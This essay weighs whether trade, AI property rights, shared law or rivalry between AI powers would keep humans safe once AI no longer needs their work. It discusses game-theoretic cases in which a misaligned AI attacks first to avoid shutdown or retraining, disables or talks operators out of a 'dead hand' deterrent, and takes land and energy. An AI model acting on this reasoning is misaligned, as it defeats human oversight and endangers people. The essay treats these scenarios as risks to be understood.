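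An AI power that needed human engineers, and the farmers who feed them, could still do without many of the world's eight billion people. It could also use people's work without leaving them free. The Dutch East India Company ran Banda's nutmeg groves with enslaved people after conquering the islands, and French factories supplied Germany under occupation. Brooks raised the problem of telling whether an engineer is thinking or shirking, but an AI that understood the work better than the engineer did might overcome it.

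Legal consent is useful to an AI as long as millions of people act on it, for example by honouring the AI's payments and connecting its servers. An AI power might keep human governments to rule on its behalf, as Germany did with the Vichy government in France, leaving people alive but under the AI's control.

### Trade as a way out of conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the most detailed case that trade could keep people safe. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They focus mainly on "moderate-power" AI, which might win a war against humans but could not count on winning with few losses.

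They expect conflict because AI companies will probably build some systems whose goals differ from their own. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain such a system, and a system that foresees this has good reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players and use these invented payoffs:

| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 |
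| **Humans attack** | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 | 1,000 each |

For humans, an "attack" includes shutting the AIs down. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A contract not to fight would not help, because the winner of a war would leave no court able to enforce it. A law against deleting AIs might help, but only with some payoffs. In one version, humans obey the law but still make the AIs work for them, which gives humans 3,500 and the AIs 1,500. The AIs accept this because fighting back would get them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone, so at least one side would have no reason to accept the arrangement.

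Salib and Goldstein look to ordinary trade for protection. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each gains 5,001 over 1,667 trades, more than it could get from a one-sided attack.

This calculation counts a gain in the distant future as heavily as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount per trade is tiny. If each trade counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 per cent. If the two sides traded once a day, a discount of 0.06 per cent per trade would be about 20 per cent a year.

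The same formula applies if d is the chance that trade will end after each round. An AI that expected a yearly chance above 20 per cent of being cut off would therefore gain more by attacking, which resembles Copeland's argument about states that expect to lose their supplies. Larger trades would make the AI more patient, but the payoffs are invented, so they cannot show how patient a real AI would be.

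The payoffs would also change as AI improved, because an attack would become easier and human work would probably become less valuable. Salib and Goldstein accept that trading away human resources would protect people only until the AIs had those resources. After that, people would be protected only if the AIs needed their labour. Like Noah Smith, they think this need could last a long time if AIs were short of chips, but not if they were short of energy.

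Property rights could help an AI grow strong enough that it no longer needed to trade with humans. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight and from investing in weapons, and would punish violations severely. These rules could restrain an AI that still valued its place in the human economy, but not one that could already overpower everyone. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would make no difference with such an AI.

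Even when trade is worth more than war, each side would still rather attack first than wait to be attacked. To make peace more likely, Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Giving up something valuable at that stage would be better evidence of good intentions than a promise made under threat.

### Making conquest expensive

Salib and Goldstein also argue that people could be safe because fighting them would destroy resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could then expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 per cent.

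If the destruction were the same but the AIs had a 95 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 76 per cent from a war and humans 4 per cent. Humans might still keep between 4 and 24 per cent in a peaceful settlement. If the AIs were certain to win without destroying anything, humans would have nothing to bargain with.

Humans could try to deter AI powers by threatening to destroy something they need. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the production of advanced AI chips. This threat might be more believable than most similar threats by small states. Taiwan would lose its main industry if it destroyed its chip plants, but humanity as a whole could manage without the most advanced AI chips because most everyday computing runs on simpler ones.

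The threat would be strongest while AIs were running out of chips, and weaker if they had large stocks or could soon rebuild the plants. An AI power might also disable the system before attacking, or persuade its operators not to use it. And if the AI power expected humans to trigger the system anyway, it would have less to lose by attacking first.

### Property and shared law

Humans might also be safe without being useful if AIs respected their property. The economist Robin Hanson argued for this approach in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly want prices they can afford and neighbours who will not rob them. Hanson thought humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves.

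Hanson did not say how likely this was. It might happen if seeing humans lose their property made AIs worry about their own. Confiscation would also be awkward if humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies or had lent each other money, for much the same reasons Angell gave about banks in different countries.

Powerful groups have often upheld the law among themselves while denying its protection to others. Before the Civil War, American courts enforced contracts between slaveholders and treated the people they enslaved as property. AIs could likewise uphold the law among themselves while denying its protection to humans.

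In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argued that nobody expects tall and short people to go to war, because they trade with and marry one another. Wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups, so he concluded that robots "well-integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us." But Jews were well integrated into the German economy in 1933, and this did not protect them from the Holocaust.

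Hanson was mainly imagining computer copies of particular human brains, which might keep human attachments that other kinds of AI would lack. Even so, in a reader comment at Econlib (2016), he estimated a chance of up to 30 per cent that such copies would exterminate humanity within a year of their creation.

Like Barnett, Hanson thought that people who owned property could live comfortably even if wages collapsed. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) disputes this, arguing that humans would not, by default, keep collecting the profits of a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start.

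### Ants, horses and sunlight

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace replied that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as clearing pipes or chasing away other insects. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, which is probably cheaper than paying a person to sweep it.

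Grace thinks people do not hire ants because they cannot tell ants what to do or promise them a reward. If people could offer the ants in a house honey in the garden in exchange for leaving, both sides would benefit. AI can already talk to people, so this obstacle would not prevent it from trading with them.

This is a good answer to the claim that the strong never have a reason to trade with the weak, but it does not show that AI would always have a reason to trade with people. As Grace notes, ants can do many things that people cannot, while AI may eventually do everything that people can. Horses are a closer comparison, because people could direct their work quite well and still replaced most of them. If people made a deal to move out of AI's way, they would survive but lose their land.

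Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks trade would not save people. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he answers people who expect AI to leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy if it left a gap for the Earth.

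Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. The amount would make no difference to Arnault, but he would still not give it to just anyone who asked. He would also not pay $77 for a biscuit, even if it were worth that much to him, because he could buy one for less elsewhere.

People could buy their sunlight from an AI only if they used it to make something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do this, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that they could. He gives the example of the European settlement of the Americas, where trade with Native Americans could have made the Europeans richer, but taking their land could be more profitable still.

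This is the same condition for seizure that applied to the mine, and the surviving share here is very high because sunlight keeps arriving after its users die. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for land and energy and weakest for skilled work.

It also has a narrower purpose than some readers assumed. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky explained that it refutes only the idea that AIs would spare humanity because doing so would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive would need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI could easily spare that much energy, but Yudkowsky's point is that it would have to care about people to do so.

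However, if an AI would give up very little by sparing people, a weaker motive would be enough. If taking the sunlight that reaches the Earth would add only 0.45 billionths to an AI's income, even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything by doing so would be enough to deter it. Fear of other AIs, or a law it shared with them, might therefore protect people. But this helps only after AI has spread through the solar system, because at first the Earth's power stations and chip plants would be nearly everything it could use.

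### When governments and companies stop needing people

People could lose their influence without an AI power attacking anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot function without them. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But a strike has no force if AI can do the work, and consumers without wages have less to spend.

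A government that lives on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to faster competitors, which could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes could reinforce one another even if no AI tried to take over.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that get their income from oil or minerals to neglect their people. A ruler with oil money does not need a productive population to tax, and so has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine fear that AI could give every government and large company a similar source of income. If machines could also fight and keep order, rulers would not even need soldiers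 and police officers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps on dividends or state payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and other necessities because AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials. The difference resembles that between a country losing its independence and its people dying. However, people who survive only because someone else pays for their upkeep would be in danger if the payments stopped.

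Some resource-rich states serve their citizens well. Norway invests its oil revenue in a public fund and has generous public services. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its people could vote out a government that kept the money for itself. In Equatorial Guinea, one family has held power since before the oil boom, and many of its people have stayed poor.

Qatar and Kuwait are harder to reconcile with the view that rulers look after people because they need their work. Foreigners make up most of the workforce in both countries, yet citizens receive free health care, education and often government jobs. The foreign workers are more necessary to the economy but have far fewer rights, so belonging to the community evidently matters more there than being useful.

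Democracies also spend heavily on retired people, most of whom will never work again. Retired people can vote, and many younger people love their parents and expect to grow old themselves.

These examples show that institutions can keep serving people whose work they do not need. But the rulers in all of them are human. Gulf rulers have relatives among their citizens and could face a revolt if they cut off benefits. A small group of humans who controlled powerful AI might have some of the same reasons to keep supporting other people, but an AI that ruled alone might have none, so the examples are less reassuring about that case.

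*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could stop most production of advanced chips and keep people necessary for longer. But such an interruption would delay people's loss of influence without removing its causes, and AI progress was rapid in 2026.

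### Several rival AI powers

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, reasoning that copies of a single system with the same goals might act together. If there were several AI powers with different goals, one of them might rescue humans.

Suppose human-run chip plants were worth 50 a year to one AI power, and defending them against a rival would cost it 20. It would gain 30 by defending them, and might also protect the people who ran them. But it would gain more by staying out of the fight if the rival offered it 35 a year from the captured plants. The English company had a similar incentive to stay out on Banda because of its agreement with the Dutch. The AI power would be more likely to rescue the workers if nobody else could run the plants, because the rival would then have little to share.

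A rival that did not need the plants might destroy them to weaken the AI power that did. Humans would then be in danger because of their usefulness, as Swedes were when Britain planned to seize or wreck their iron mines. A dead-hand system would not deter such a rival, since it would destroy the plants, as the rival wanted.

Rivalry could protect people in other ways. AI powers that feared one another might prefer to leave some territory neutral, as Italy preferred a neutral Switzerland to a longer border with Germany. They might also want reliable property law among themselves, which could give humans the protection Hanson hoped for. But an AI power preparing for war would have less to spare for people who did not help it win. Competition would put it under the same pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to face.

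### How humanity differs from a small state

Conquerors have nearly always needed people, even if not the particular people they conquered. On Banda, for example, the Dutch East India Company still had to bring in others to pick the nutmeg. An AI power with enough robots would not need anyone. When small states vanished, their inhabitants usually lived on as workers, taxpayers or fellow citizens, but this is weak evidence of what an AI power would do with people who could fill none of these roles.

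Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders to kill civilians, and public opinion at home or abroad can also make a government hold back. These restraints have often failed, worst of all in the Second World War. An AI power might lack them, or it might have stronger ones if its makers had trained it well.

A small state can also appeal to a powerful ally, but humanity as a whole could appeal only to another AI power, which might be almost as dangerous as the attacker.

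In other ways, humans start from a better position than a small state. In late 2026 they still control the electricity, factories and computers that AI runs on, so they are the stronger side. They can also decide how much power to hand over and how quickly, whereas Sweden could not decide how strong Germany would become. This advantage depends on governments and companies acting together, which is difficult when each fears that a rival will move first.

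Humans also have some influence over the goals of AI systems. Switzerland could make an invasion less profitable, but it could not train Germany to care about the Swiss. AI companies try to give their systems good values, although their methods are still unreliable. An AI that cared about people would protect them whether or not it needed their work.
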